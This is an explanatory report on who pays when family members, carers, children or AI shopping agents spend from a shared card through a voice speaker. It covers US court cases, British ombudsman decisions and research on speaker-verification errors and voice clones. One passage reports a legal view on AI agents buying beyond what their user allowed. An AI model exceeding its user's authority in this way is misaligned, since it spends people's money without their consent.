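The Second Circuit took Utah's side in the jet-fuel case, though it acknowledged that courts were divided. The court considered it "totally unrealistic" to expect an issuer to tell numerous merchants about each customer's private restrictions. That reasoning is convincing for a partial limit such as "Ben may buy food only", which Ana's bank can't enforce if it sees only a shop and an amount. It is much less convincing for "Ben may no longer use my card", because the bank can cancel the number without telling merchants anything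 about Ben. The court pointed to cancellation as the cardholder's remedy, so Ana would be wise to ask for a new number in the same message.

### Bills that nobody checked

A cardholder can also create apparent authority by neglect, though federal appeals courts disagree about what kind of neglect is enough. In the Second Circuit's *Minskoff v. American Express Travel Related Services Company Inc* (1996), Minskoff, the head of a property firm, hired an assistant, Susan Blumenfeld, whose duties included opening his mail and reviewing his card statements. She obtained American Express cards in her own name without his knowledge and charged more than $300,000 to them, paying the bills with about twenty forged cheques. American Express sent at least 28 statements listing her as a cardholder, but Minskoff looked at none of them.

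The court held that Blumenfeld had no authority at first, since nobody gives authority to someone who obtains a card by fraud. But Minskoff's failure to read the statements was negligent, and it gave Blumenfeld apparent authority for later charges. American Express had to bear the charges made before Minskoff had received the first statement showing the fraud and had a reasonable time to examine it, and Minskoff had to bear the rest.

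The D.C. Circuit rejected this in the DBI case, on very similar facts. Kathy Moore, an accounting manager at DBI, got herself added to the company's American Express account and spent $133,254.79 on personal items in about ten months. The judges found no duty to read statements. They reasoned that an issuer can't infer anything from a customer's silence, because the statement may never have reached her, and that Congress had placed the risk of fraud mainly on issuers. DBI still lost most of its case, because every bill had been paid in full with company cheques after statements arrived showing Moore's name and purchases. Those payments led American Express reasonably to believe that she was allowed to spend. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to decide how many payments it took to create that impression.

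According to the Third Circuit's *Azur v. Chase Bank, USA* (2010), Francis Azur's assistant, Michele Vanek, took more than $1 million in cash advances on a card he did not know he had. She withdrew $200 to $700 at a time, typically twice a day, for almost seven years. The court, which covers Pennsylvania, preferred the D.C. Circuit's "more nuanced analysis" to the Second Circuit's. Azur still lost because someone had paid at least 65 statements without protest, and Chase could reasonably infer that the charges were authorised.

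The two approaches differ less than they appear to. In all three cases the dishonest employee made the payments, and it is awkward to call them the cardholder's conduct when an agent's own acts are not supposed to create apparent authority. The D.C. Circuit could reply that Moore did have the job of receiving bills and issuing company cheques. But Vanek forged Azur's signature on the cheques she wrote, so the Third Circuit relied on his failure to review his bank statements or supervise her, which is very close to the negligence rule it had declined to adopt.

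Chase telephoned three times about suspicious withdrawals. Nobody responded to the first call, but after the second someone called back, answered the security questions and confirmed the withdrawals. After the third, a caller confirmed them again. Chase's records described one caller as female, although the only cardholder was a man. The court thought the correct answers made Chase's belief more reasonable. If a household agent asks for a spoken PIN, Ben could overhear it and use it, and his correct answer could likewise become evidence against Ana.

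Many households pay their card bills automatically. The D.C. Circuit distinguished this arrangement from DBI's because a customer whose bank pays each month may have no notice of the charges. Ana would have a good argument in that court that her payments proved nothing. She might still have trouble recovering the money in Pennsylvania, because the Third Circuit also held that this part of the Act limits what a cardholder owes but does not entitle her to reimbursement for what she has already paid. The other two courts had assumed that a cardholder could get the money back.

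### Ben and the carer at the kitchen speaker

A bank or judge applying these decisions to Ana's speaker would first ask whether she handed over the means of payment. She did so for both the carer and Ben by letting them spend from her card, though neither holds one. She told the carer to order food for her mother, and in practice she has allowed Ben's grocery orders by paying for them for a year.

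The next question is whether the merchant or the issuer could see the limit. Neither could see the carer's limit. An $18 order of groceries that the carer takes home looks just like a permitted one, just as Schley's charter fuel looked permitted to the sellers. Ana would probably have to pay and then try to recover the money from the carer.

Ben's console is a different kind of purchase from his groceries, but that helps Ana only if somebody knew that he was limited to food. Suppose she had entered that limit in the agent's settings. If Amazon sells the console from its own stock, the seller has the limit in its own records, and Ana is in a stronger position than Stieger was with his missing letter. If the agent buys from another shop, that shop may never receive the limit. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* recommends that companies offering such agents consider protocols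 for telling other parties how far the agent's authority goes.

If Ana has paid a year of grocery bills without complaint, that is good evidence that Ben is allowed to buy groceries. It is little evidence that he may buy a console, and Ana's card statement doesn't show that Ben ordered anything, since every order appears as hers. The D.C. Circuit stressed that DBI's statements had named Moore. The Third Circuit thought it made no difference that Vanek was never named on Azur's account, so an issuer in Pennsylvania could rely more on Ana's record of payment. Even there, one $600 purchase after a year of $18 orders departs from the pattern. If Ana pays for the console without protest and Ben buys another in the spring, she will find the second one much harder to dispute.

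The last question is whether Ana withdrew permission and whom she told. Ben's actual authority ends when he learns that she has revoked it. Under the American Law Institute's formulation, his apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that he has actual authority. Ana should therefore tell the platform, because it is the only company that might be able to refuse Ben's orders and still accept hers. She should also tell the issuer, because of the federal commentary. If neither acts, she can delete the card from the speaker. Courts have repeatedly faulted cardholders for not taking the card back, and a judge might fault Ana for not deleting it, even though she would then be unable to use it there herself.

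### When the merchant sees only a stored card

All this assumes that somebody formed a belief about Ben, but an online shop that sees only Ana's stored card thinks it is dealing with Ana. Judge Ruiz raised this difficulty in a footnote to the Stieger dissent. When Garrett signed as "P. Stieger", she arguably did not present herself as anyone's agent, and if so, she could not have bound Stieger through apparent authority. Nobody had argued the point, so the court did not decide it. The same is true of almost every order through a shared speaker, because the person ordering does not claim to be anyone's agent. If judges accepted the argument, Ana could avoid being bound by most purchases she had not actually permitted.

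Issuers have two replies. First, Chase won the Azur case without having formed any belief about Vanek in particular. The court required only that Chase believe the charges on Azur's account were authorised. Second, the Restatement has a separate rule, estoppel, under which a person who carelessly causes a seller to believe that a transaction is on her account may be liable if the seller justifiably relies on that belief to its detriment. This rule could apply even if the shop had never heard of Ben, as long as it shipped the console because it thought Ana was buying. The dispute would then be whether Ana was careless to leave a working card in a shared kitchen.

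Whether the speaker counts as conduct by Ana probably depends on what she did with it. If she set up a profile for Ben and switched on purchasing, she did something quite like choosing Schley as pilot and handing him the card. Leaving the factory settings alone is much weaker evidence, especially in a dispute with the company that chose them. Those settings would be the only basis for holding her to the weekend visitor's order.

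The platform's own knowledge may also count against it. If it matches the voice to Ben's profile and has a food-only limit on file, it can hardly claim a reasonable belief that he may buy a console. The seller has that knowledge too when the platform is also the merchant, but when the two are separate, the issuer may know about neither the voice nor the limit. The Second Circuit expressly left open whether an issuer must show that it reasonably believed the user had authority, or only that the merchant reasonably believed so.

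Under the CFPB commentary, a cardholder owes nothing when a person without authority orders goods over the internet using only the details on the card. But if Ben had apparent authority, Ana owes the full $600.

No American court appears to have decided whether a household member's order through an AI agent binds the cardholder, whether saving a card on a shared speaker creates apparent authority, or whether the agent itself can have such authority. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the credit-card standard arguably covers an AI agent that goes beyond what its user allowed. If so, Ana would owe for the agent's purchases beyond what she allowed, as the jet company owed for Schley's.

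The closest ruling on AI shopping agents concerns access to a website. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, Amazon sued Perplexity, which makes one such agent, and won an order in March 2026. The court granted it on the ground that a user's permission does not override a merchant's ban. The trade publication Forkast reported that the Ninth Circuit later disagreed, treated the agent as a tool that the user operates, and sent the case back. The judges added that the legal treatment of such agents "will doubtless change."

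If courts carry that view over to payments, the speaker, like a telephone, is not a legal agent. Ben would have used Ana's card himself, so the lent-card cases would apply to him directly. If courts instead treat the software as a legal agent, they will have to decide both what Ana allowed it to buy and whether she allowed it to take orders from Ben.

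## Deciding complaints about children's purchases: British ombudsman decisions

The American card cases mostly concern spending by adults. In Britain, parents and grandparents have taken disputes about children's spending to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against banks and other financial firms. Its decisions are probably the closest guide to Cleo's $60 order, although none of those discussed here involved a voice assistant.

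The Financial Ombudsman Service resolves around 200,000 disputes a year as an informal alternative to the courts, according to its *Modernising the Redress System* (2026). A customer must complain to the bank first. An investigator then gives a view, and if either side rejects it, an ombudsman makes a final decision. That decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it (MoneySavingExpert, 2026). Since April 2026 the service has been able to award up to £455,000 for most complaints.

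Ombudsmen decide what is fair and reasonable. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Disputed transactions*, they consider the law, regulators' rules, industry codes and good practice at the time. They can rule against a bank that acted within the law, though in March 2026 a change to the fair and reasonable test was awaiting legislation. They have no power over the game maker or the app store, so they can only decide in favour of the parent or the bank. The FTC, by contrast, could consider whether Apple had billed parents properly.

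### When a payment counts as authorised

Under regulation 67 of the *Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. If she did not, regulation 76 normally requires the bank to refund her by the end of the next business day after it learns of the payment. She must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months. If she denies authorising it, the bank must prove that it passed the bank's authentication checks, but correct card details alone do not prove that she consented.

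A customer who was grossly negligent with her card or passwords can be liable for the whole loss, but regulation 77 exempts her from liability for most purchases made online or by phone unless she acted fraudulently. A parent who carelessly left a card where a child could use it online therefore owes nothing, provided the payments were unauthorised.

Banks usually answer that the child had apparent authority. Regulation 67 does not mention apparent authority, but ombudsmen apply it. For credit cards they can also rely on the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which protects a customer from other people's spending unless the law treats the spender as her agent. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6322416*, a 2026 decision about adult relatives, gives the usual version of the rule, which is that a customer who hands someone a card to make one payment has made that person her agent and is bound by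 how the agent uses the card. The ombudsman in *DRN-4861484* pointed out that she need not know the details of each payment.

Unlike the American courts, the ombudsmen concentrate on what the parent did to let the child pay, and say little about what the shop or bank believed.

### Eight decisions on children's spending

The Financial Ombudsman Service ruled for the banks in *DRN7948846*, *DRN-4871634*, *DRN-5831081* and *DRN-6134988*, and for the customers in *DRN-3484694*, *DRN-3774136*, *DRN-3760006* and *DRN-4986701*. Its published decisions identify customers only by their initials.

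| Customer and year | Where the card was, and how it got there | What the adult had allowed | Amount in dispute | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr C, 2021 | His 10-year-old son's gaming account; Mr C typed it in, unaware that the account would save it | Purchases for which his children gave him cash | About £590 | Bank |
| Mr V, 2024 | His child's device; Mr V registered it | A couple of in-app purchases | Over £4,000 | Bank |
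| Mrs H, 2025 | Her granddaughter's tablet; Mrs H linked her PayPal account | Games, if the girl asked first | About £3,000 | Bank |
| Miss B, 2026 | Her own phone with Apple Pay, which she gave to her young son | Household spending, and some games | Not stated | Bank |
| Mrs G, 2022 | A games console; she gave her son the details, unaware that the console would save them | Specific purchases | Not stated | Customer |
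| Mr L, 2023 | An account on his wife's phone, which the couple had set up to require a password | One £4.49 upgrade | £416.29 | Customer |
| Ms W, 2023 | A console in another household, registered to her grandson's stepfather; she did not know it had her card | Two purchases of £7.99 | Over £800 | Customer |
| Mrs H, 2024 | Probably her own Google Play account, from her earlier use | Downloading one game for her daughter | £912.31 | Customer |

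None of the eight had agreed to the disputed spending, so the lack of specific permission cannot explain who won. The four who lost had all given the child a way to pay. Mr C, Mr V and the grandmother attached a card or PayPal account to something the child used, and Miss B handed the child a phone that could make payments.

The limits these complainants had set privately did not help their cases. The grandmother had told the girl to ask before buying anything. Miss B was seriously ill, and her son was caring for her and running the house. She left Apple Pay on the phone so that he could pay for household things, and he spent heavily on games. The ombudsman was sympathetic, but held that by trusting him with Apple Pay, Miss B had given him authority to use the account in general. The ombudsman also noted that Miss B had let him make other gaming purchases and had had many months to notice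 the spending.

The customers who won had usually either not known that their card could be used or kept a password secret. Ms W had no account with the retailer, and its confirmation emails went to someone else. In Mr L's case, the parents said from their first call to the bank that each purchase needed a password and that their son did not have it. Tesco Bank offered no evidence that they had consented, so the ombudsman believed them without examining how the account worked. Nobody explained how the boy got past the password. His mother had typed it to approve the £4.49 upgrade, and he may then have been able to make further purchases for a time without it, as Apple and Google once allowed.

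A parent who knowingly stored a card can still get a refund if purchases required a password the parent hadn't shared. In *DRN-5017515* (2024), Mr B had saved his card with a merchant for a monthly subscription. His son saw him enter his details for a genuine purchase and then spent about £1,000 on virtual items. The ombudsman ordered HSBC to refund the money because Mr B had never shared the security details needed to make purchases. The same ombudsman later decided against Miss B, who had given her son both the phone and her details.

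Where a parent stores a card can matter more than what the child does. In *DRN-4725788* (2024), a man bought gaming vouchers for a relative to avoid registering his card with the gaming platform. Someone in his family, probably using his phone, then bought more than 70 further vouchers. He recovered £5,256.31, even though many of the payments had passed an extra security check on that phone. The ombudsman added that the man would probably have been responsible for the spending if he had registered his card with the platform.

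### Where similar facts led to different results

The cases of Mr C and Mrs G are hard to distinguish. Each had agreed to particular purchases, and neither knew that the system had saved the card. The ombudsman in Mr C's case thought she could not hold the bank responsible for his ignorance. In Mrs G's case, a different ombudsman treated the same ignorance as a reason to find that Mrs G had authorised only the purchases she knew about.

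One difference is that Mr C entered the card details into his son's account himself, while Mrs G gave her son the details and then took the card back. That is a weak reason for opposite results, since giving a child the card details seems, if anything, to show more trust. Apparent authority depends on how things look, not on what the customer intended, which supports the decision against Mr C but also implies that Mrs G should have lost.

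In the Google Play decision, Mrs H's card was probably in her account because she had used the store before, and the ombudsman refused to hold her responsible for how Google had set up the account and stored her card. Mr C could have made the same argument about his son's gaming account. In both cases a company outside the complaint had stored the card, and the ombudsman had to place the loss on a parent or a bank that had not chosen to store it.

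Investigators and ombudsmen within the service also disagreed with each other. The investigator had sided with Mr C and against Mrs G, and the ombudsmen reversed both views. In the PayPal case, the investigator wanted Santander to refund the larger payments from the evening of December 29, but the ombudsman refused. In each of these disputes, somebody had rejected the investigator's view, so the cases are likely to be harder than average and cannot show how often parents win.

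Customers who argued that they had withdrawn permission have also had mixed results. In Mr V's case, the ombudsman said that removing the card from the device, blocking purchases with parental controls or cancelling the card would have counted as withdrawal. But in *DRN-3720696* (2022), an ombudsman accepted that a woman with memory loss had arguably withdrawn a relative's authority by disputing earlier gaming payments. Lloyds knew that she was vulnerable and had blocked four gaming payments, but it had not blocked her card. It had to refund the payments that followed, apart from sums a gaming company had already returned.

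In *DRN-5669360* (2025), Miss S told PayPal in September 2023 that her son had made payments without permission, but she did not cut off his access. The ombudsman refused to make PayPal refund payments from the following December and January, because the boy would still have appeared to have authority. This seems harsh, because regulation 67 lets a customer withdraw consent to a series of payments at any time and does not require her to remove the card as well. In practice, a parent is safer withdrawing consent and removing the card.

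### Spending that the bank should have questioned

Even when a child had apparent authority, a bank may have to refund payments it should have stopped as suspicious. In *DRN-3687633* (2022), a grandmother let her grandson use her phone to buy things on Google Play. Tesco Bank contacted her on October 3, 2021 about nine payments totalling around £75, and she confirmed they were genuine. Nearly 150 more followed, worth over £3,000. The ombudsman held that the boy had apparent authority, but that Tesco should have checked again on October 17, when almost £500 went to Google Play in one day. Tesco had to refund the payments from that day onwards.

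The ombudsman did not hold Santander liable in the PayPal case, although the spending was more concentrated than in the Tesco case. On December 31, 2024, the granddaughter made five payments of £199 in fifteen hours, a total of £995. The ombudsman noted that the account had paid the same merchant several times a month before, so seeing it on the statement was not unusual. That explains part of the difference between the outcomes, but earlier payments to Google Play had not excused Tesco, even though its customer had confirmed them. In both cases, the main warning sign was a sudden jump in the amount.

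A single $60 order would hardly alert a bank. Cleo's case would depend on whether Ana had given her authority.

### A six-year-old's $800 in New Zealand

In April 2026, New Zealand's Financial Services Complaints Limited (FSCL), which also runs an ombudsman service, publicised a case similar to that of Ana's shared speaker. According to FSCL's *Computer gaming gets out of control*, a father it calls Stephen had saved his card on his gaming computer for in-game purchases. His six-year-old son, Flynn, also played on it. In about a month, Flynn bought $800 of gems in more than 100 small payments, without realising that they cost his father money.

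The gaming company refused a refund because Flynn had used the gems, and the card provider denied liability. Stephen could not afford food, so FSCL asked the provider to consider settling on compassionate grounds. The provider repaid everything as a one-off goodwill gesture, and FSCL closed the case without a full investigation. Other parents can therefore learn little about their rights from the case, although 1News' *Warning issued after 6yo spends $800 on in-game purchases* brought it to a wider audience.

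FSCL's *Saved cards and mistyped numbers* (2026) warns that a card issuer will probably not have to reimburse someone who failed to protect a card and PIN. In Britain, carelessness alone would not defeat a claim over most online purchases. An ombudsman there would have to decide whether Stephen had given Flynn authority by letting him play on a computer with a saved card. Mrs H won after letting her daughter download a game from Google Play, so Stephen would have had a reasonable chance.

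### Cleo's game credits

Suppose Ana lived in Britain and disputed the charge for Cleo's credits. If she had set up a voice profile for Cleo and let it charge her card, her case would closely resemble those of Mr V and the grandmother with the PayPal account. She would probably have to pay because she had attached her card to something meant for the child, even though she had told Cleo to ask first.

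A profile that only recognises Cleo for music and homework gives her no new way to pay. If Ana had also put purchases behind a PIN that Cleo did not know, she could rely on the decisions for Mr L and Mr B. *DRN-4795347* (2024) offers a little more support. A father had opened a Revolut Junior account, linked to his own, for his 12-year-old son. The ombudsman did not treat this as apparent authority, because the father had opened the account mainly to keep track of the boy's spending. She ordered a refund of £2,945.69, but she also doubted that the son had made the payments, so the decision is of limited help where the child clearly did.

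If all Ana did was leave the speaker open to everyone, the closest British decision is the one on Google Play. She stored her card for her own shopping and let Cleo use the speaker for other things. Her bank could cite the decision on Miss B, who knowingly left Apple Pay on a phone her son used. But Miss B had asked her son to spend with it, while Ana never asked Cleo to buy anything. Ana has the better argument, though Mr C's case shows she could not be sure of winning.

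The profile with purchasing switched on is the closer of the two arrangements to the decided cases, and those cases favour the bank. A parent who takes the trouble to give her child a profile may therefore be worse off than one who lets anybody in the kitchen use the card, unless she also restricts what the profile can buy.

Ana could lose her advantage with the open speaker by permitting one purchase. If she had let Cleo order $5 of credits by voice last month, knowing the same card would stay available, the bank could argue that she had to act to prevent the next order. Mr V lost on that ground, and Tesco's customer lost the part of her claim that covered payments before October 17. To be safe, Ana would have needed to switch off voice purchasing or add a PIN as soon as the $5 order went through.

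## Recognising who is speaking

In several of the British decisions, parents recovered their money because a purchase had required a password that the child did not have. Ana's voice seems an even better safeguard, because she can't forget it or leave it on the kitchen table, and checking it takes no effort on her part. Its value depends on how often a system accepts someone else's voice as Ana's and how often it rejects hers.

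Speaker verification tests whether a voice sample matches the stored voice of one named person. Speech recognition is a separate task that turns spoken words into text, so an agent can transcribe an order perfectly without identifying who gave it.

### From a voice to a score

*ChildAugment* (Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen, 2024) divides the process into three phases. In the first, engineers train a neural network on recordings of many speakers until it can turn any stretch of speech into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. Two recordings of the same person should produce similar lists even if the words differ. In the second phase, enrolment, Ana reads a few sentences aloud and the system stores an embedding of her voice, often called a voiceprint. In the third, verification, the system makes an embedding from a new order and compares it with the stored one.

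One widely used network, ECAPA-TDNN, produces 192 numbers for each sample, according to Cavalcanti, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the performance of automatic speaker recognition using twin speech*. The usual comparison treats each list as an arrow in a space of 192 dimensions and measures how closely the two arrows point the same way. If e is the new embedding and c is the stored one, the score is

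s = (e · c) / (|e| × |c|)

Here e · c is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in e and c, and |e| and |c| are the lengths of the arrows. The score s runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means the arrows point in the same direction. The system accepts the speaker if s reaches a threshold chosen in advance.

Even the right person usually scores well below 1. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which recordings made within a day of enrolment scored 0.538 on average. The threshold was 0.4751, so ordinary variation in someone's voice could make the system reject a genuine attempt.

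### Checking one person or searching the household

Verification checks a claim about who is speaking, such as "this is Ana", and either accepts or rejects it. People rarely say who they are when they talk to a kitchen speaker, so the device usually has to identify them instead. It compares the new embedding with those of every enrolled member, picks the best match and checks whether that match is good enough.

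*openFEAT* (2022) distinguishes two versions of speaker identification. In closed-set identification, every speaker is known to be enrolled, and the system only has to choose among them. In open-set identification, the speaker may be a guest. A closed-set system would be dangerous in a household with a stored card, because it would identify a visitor as whichever resident they sounded most like.

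*Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition* (Sholokhov, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists "passive enrollment" among the difficulties of household recognition, meaning that the system learns voices without being told whose they are. That may be good enough for choosing music, but a match with such a profile shows only that the same voice has spoken before. For spending, somebody has to confirm at enrolment that the voice is Ana's.

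### How the threshold trades one error for another

Three rates describe how well a system performs. The false acceptance rate is the share of attempts by other people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of attempts by the right person that it wrongly refuses. As *Koopman Regularized Deep Speech Disentanglement for Speaker Verification* (2026) explains, researchers calculate both at every possible threshold. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. It is convenient for comparing systems, but a product does not have to use that threshold.

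Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more genuine users. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the equal error rate on recordings made within a day of enrolment was 9.7%, meaning that at one threshold the system accepted 9.7% of other people and refused the right person 9.7% of the time. When they raised the threshold so that only about 2% of other people got through, the system refused the right person 29.8% of the time.

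Suppose the speaker hears 100 orders given in Ana's name, 80 by Ana and 20 by Cleo. The first row below uses invented rates for a good system. The other two apply the rates Zhang and colleagues measured to the same orders, although the people speaking in their study were not a parent and child.

| Setting | False rejection | False acceptance | Ana's orders accepted (of 80) | Cleo's orders accepted (of 20) |
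|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 2% | 5% | 78.4 | 1 |
| Measured, equal error rate | 9.7% | 9.7% | 72.2 | 1.9 |
| Measured, stricter threshold | 29.8% | 2% | 56.2 | 0.4 |

In the measured system, the stricter threshold stops about one and a half more of Cleo's orders but also sixteen more of Ana's, so most families would probably switch it off.

How far to trust a match depends on how often each person orders, as well as on the system's error rates. In the invented example, the system accepts 79.4 orders as Ana's, but one is Cleo's, so about 1.3% of matches are wrong. If Cleo placed 80 of the orders and Ana only 20, the same system would accept 19.6 of Ana's and 4 of Cleo's, and 17% of its matches would be wrong. A bank that sees "voice matched" on a disputed order therefore needs to know who else was likely to have been ordering.

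### What happens when someone keeps trying

A false acceptance rate describes one attempt, and a child may make many. At a rate of 1%, each attempt has a 99% chance of failing. If 30 attempts were independent, the chance that all of them failed would be 0.99^30, or about 74%. That leaves about a 26% chance of at least one success.

Attempts by the same sibling are not independent, because they all come from the same voice. An average of 1% may combine a few people whom the system often mistakes for Ana with many whom it never does. A sister whose voice passes 10% of the time would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 tries, even before she learned which tone worked.

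*Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of clustering in a related task, in which AI models judged whether recorded speakers were over 13. All 28 children in one part of the test were aged 5 to 10. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered yes 6.1% of the time. The researchers tested each child 27 times with different background noises, and the model was wrong at least once about 67.9% of the children. That figure would have been about 82% if the errors had been independent, but they were concentrated on some of the children.

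An agent can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts and asking for a different kind of check after two or three failures. It should also tell Ana about repeated near misses on her profile.

### More profiles, more chances for a guest

Enrolling more people on a smart speaker makes it harder to reject guests' voices. In *HyVox*, Addy, Calle Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested a voice recogniser for battery-powered devices on 20 simulated households, each made up of volunteers with similar accents. With two members enrolled, it identified the right member 99.6% of the time and had an equal error rate of 5.5% when rejecting guests. With 20 enrolled, identification accuracy was 94.9% and the equal error rate was 13.2%.

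The system rejects a guest only if the guest's score against every member is below the threshold, so each new profile gives the guest another chance to match. With a threshold set for two members, the system would have accepted 32.1% of guests in a household of 20. Few homes enrol 20 people, but false matches start to increase with the third member. If a company never adjusts the threshold, its system will accept more strangers as families add relatives and carers.

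These results come from clean recordings of people reading aloud, and the chip is much less powerful than the computers behind a commercial assistant. When the researchers used single three-second clips from interviews and enrolled each speaker from only four clips, the equal error rate rose to 35.3%.

### Short orders in a noisy kitchen

One recent system has an equal error rate of 0.14% on the standard public test, which uses interview clips of celebrities. Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) cite that result in *OpenSVBench* and show that it is a poor guide to accuracy in other conditions. They ran 18 public systems on 26 sets of recordings. The average equal error rate on the celebrity collection was 31.2% with half a second of speech and 4.7% with three seconds. On a Chinese collection, the average was still 15.6% with three seconds.

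A spoken approval such as "yes, buy it" gives the agent about a second of speech from which to recognise the speaker. *DAME* (2026) reports that an ordinary system's equal error rate rose from 1.02% on full recordings to 4.33% with five seconds of speech for enrolment and one second for testing. A training method designed for short speech reduced the latter rate to 3.29%.

Kitchens cause other difficulties. In Shangguan and colleagues' tests, error rates averaged between 15.5% and 17.6% in each of four groups of recordings: short speech, distant microphones, a change of device, and people talking over each other. Several weak systems raise these averages, but even the best system had an average error rate of 9.96% across all the conditions tested. On recordings of dinner parties in people's homes, the average was 14.8% when voices overlapped a little and 30.0% when they overlapped heavily.

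A speaker's mood also affects how well a system recognises them. Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *InterBias-SV*, found an average equal error rate of 8.3% when actors both enrolled and spoke in a neutral voice, and 25.6% when they enrolled in a neutral voice and then sounded afraid. Five of the twelve models they averaged had no special training in telling speakers apart, so a good product should do better. Still, a parent shouting an order over a crying baby is unlikely to sound the way they did when they calmly set up their profile.

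An agent that holds a conversation has an advantage over older assistants because it can judge who is speaking from several sentences instead of one command. But it then has to check that the speaker has not changed between sentences. If Ana asks about the price of the console and Cleo calls out "yes", Cleo's answer would trigger the purchase even though most of the speech is Ana's.

### Children's voices

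Systems trained on adults do badly with children, whose vocal tracts are smaller and still growing. In *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification*, Zheng, Shetty and colleagues (2025) tested such a system on children from kindergarten to tenth grade. Its equal error rate was 0.8% for adults, 30.65% for kindergarteners and about 24% to 27% for children of roughly Cleo's age.

Further training on recordings of 866 children cut the kindergarten rate to 8.9% and the rate for Cleo's age to about 6.4%, but raised the adult rate to 7.01%. The researchers then combined the two versions, weighting each according to a classifier's estimate of whether the speaker is a child. The combined system kept the improvement for children and had an adult rate of 1.89%.

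These figures measure how well a system tells one child from another, which matters if Cleo has her own profile and a brother or school friend tries to use it. They don't measure how often Cleo would pass for Ana. That should be easier to prevent, because young children's embeddings in the same study formed a separate cluster from adults'. The classifier recognised 99.6% of the children's recordings and 95% of the adults'. Differences between the recordings may explain part of that success, since the children read from a script and the adults' recordings came from YouTube.

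General-purpose models are much less reliable at this. When Stewart and colleagues asked models whether a speaker was over 13, the three that gave answers misjudged children as over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of those answers, depending on the model and the recordings. Accepting a speaker as over 13 only when the model both answered yes and estimated an age of at least 13 brought the error rate below 3% in ten of twelve tests. In one of those tests, though, 23.6% of the children were still accepted at least once.

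Some of the worst failures came from software faults and model changes rather than from the voices. A fault in a software library garbled the recordings on their way to one model, which confidently estimated the children's average age at 36.8 instead of 7.4. OpenAI replaced another model during the study, and the new one refused every question about whether a child was over 13 or 18. An agent that treats a missing answer as "adult" would have let all those children through. For purchases, it is clearly safer to treat a missing answer as "child", which would have stopped them all, because an adult can always confirm the order in another way.

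### Voices that change

A voice profile goes out of date, especially a child's. *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification* (Shetty, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used yearly recordings of eight children from first to fourth grade. Its best method had an equal error rate of 8% to 20% when both recordings came from the same year, and 17% to 33% when they were one to three years apart. Eight children are too few for precise figures, but the increase fits what is known about growing voices. Cleo would probably need to enrol again every year.

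Adults' voices also change over time. Zhang and colleagues used recordings of 373 people made over 90 days, and 118 of those people returned about a year after their first session. At the stricter threshold, the share of genuine attempts that the system refused rose from 29.8% within a day to 55.6% after a year. A stronger model refused far fewer, but its rate also rose, from 5.2% to 13.0%. Other people were not accepted more often, and the first system's false acceptance rate fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.4%. An old profile therefore mainly causes inconvenience, but it becomes a security problem if Ana gets tired of being refused and turns the check off.

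The system can keep Ana's profile current by adding each accepted recording to it. But if it wrongly accepts an order from Cleo as Ana's, the profile moves a little towards Cleo's voice, which makes the next mistake more likely. Zhang and colleagues partly address this with two thresholds, a lower one for recognising a speaker and a higher one for changing the stored profile. A cautious agent could go further and update Ana's profile only after she has confirmed an order on her phone.

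### Relatives and twins

Published error rates mostly come from comparing strangers, but the people who could be mistaken for Ana at the speaker are mainly her family. In *Kinship Verification Using Voice*, Mishra and Kinnunen (2026) compared both cases using recordings of 592 public figures, some of them related. The best of three systems had an equal error rate of 5.26% for unrelated people and 9.83% for relatives. Same-sex siblings were harder to tell apart than a brother and sister.

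An overall average would have hidden this gap, because relatives made up only 3.4% of the pairs of different speakers. The combined rate was 5.41%, barely above the rate for strangers. The gap may be wider at home. *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets* (2021) notes that household members often share an accent and room acoustics, whereas Mishra and Kinnunen's public figures were recorded in many different places.

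In Ana's home, her mother may be the person most likely to be mistaken for her. Both are adult women and they are closely related, while Cleo still has a child's voice.

Identical twins are the extreme case. In an older test described by Cavalcanti and colleagues, an early system compared 49 pairs of identical twins. Its equal error rate was about 10% when they spoke their birth dates for around five seconds, and about 5% when they read a poem for a minute. Modern systems are generally better, but identical twins are still difficult for both machines and human listeners, according to Kudera, Nodi and Roegner's *Challenges for Auditory and Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2025).

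### Synthetic voices

Software can now imitate a particular person's voice well enough to fool most listeners. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, and voice models have improved since.

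Speaker verification offers little protection by itself, because it measures whose voice a sound resembles, not whether a person produced it. Zhang and colleagues relied on this when they built a test from 17,646 turns of synthetic conversation. On clean audio, a standard recogniser that kept only each speaker's first embedding mistook a returning synthetic voice for a new speaker in 0.77% of turns. The same recogniser did far worse with real people. The comparison favours the synthetic voices, because the threshold was different and the researchers had regenerated clips that strayed too far from the intended voice. Still, the result shows that a synthetic voice can be consistent enough for a recogniser to match it from one turn to another.

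Companies therefore add a second program that looks for signs of artificial speech. These detectors often do well on the kinds of fakes they were trained on but much worse on new ones. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Chandra and colleagues (2025), tested publicly available detectors on audio that had circulated online in 2024. The detectors' scores on a standard measure of accuracy were 48% lower than in earlier tests. A perfect detector scores 1 on that measure and guessing scores 0.5, so a 48% fall leaves a good detector close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic experts.

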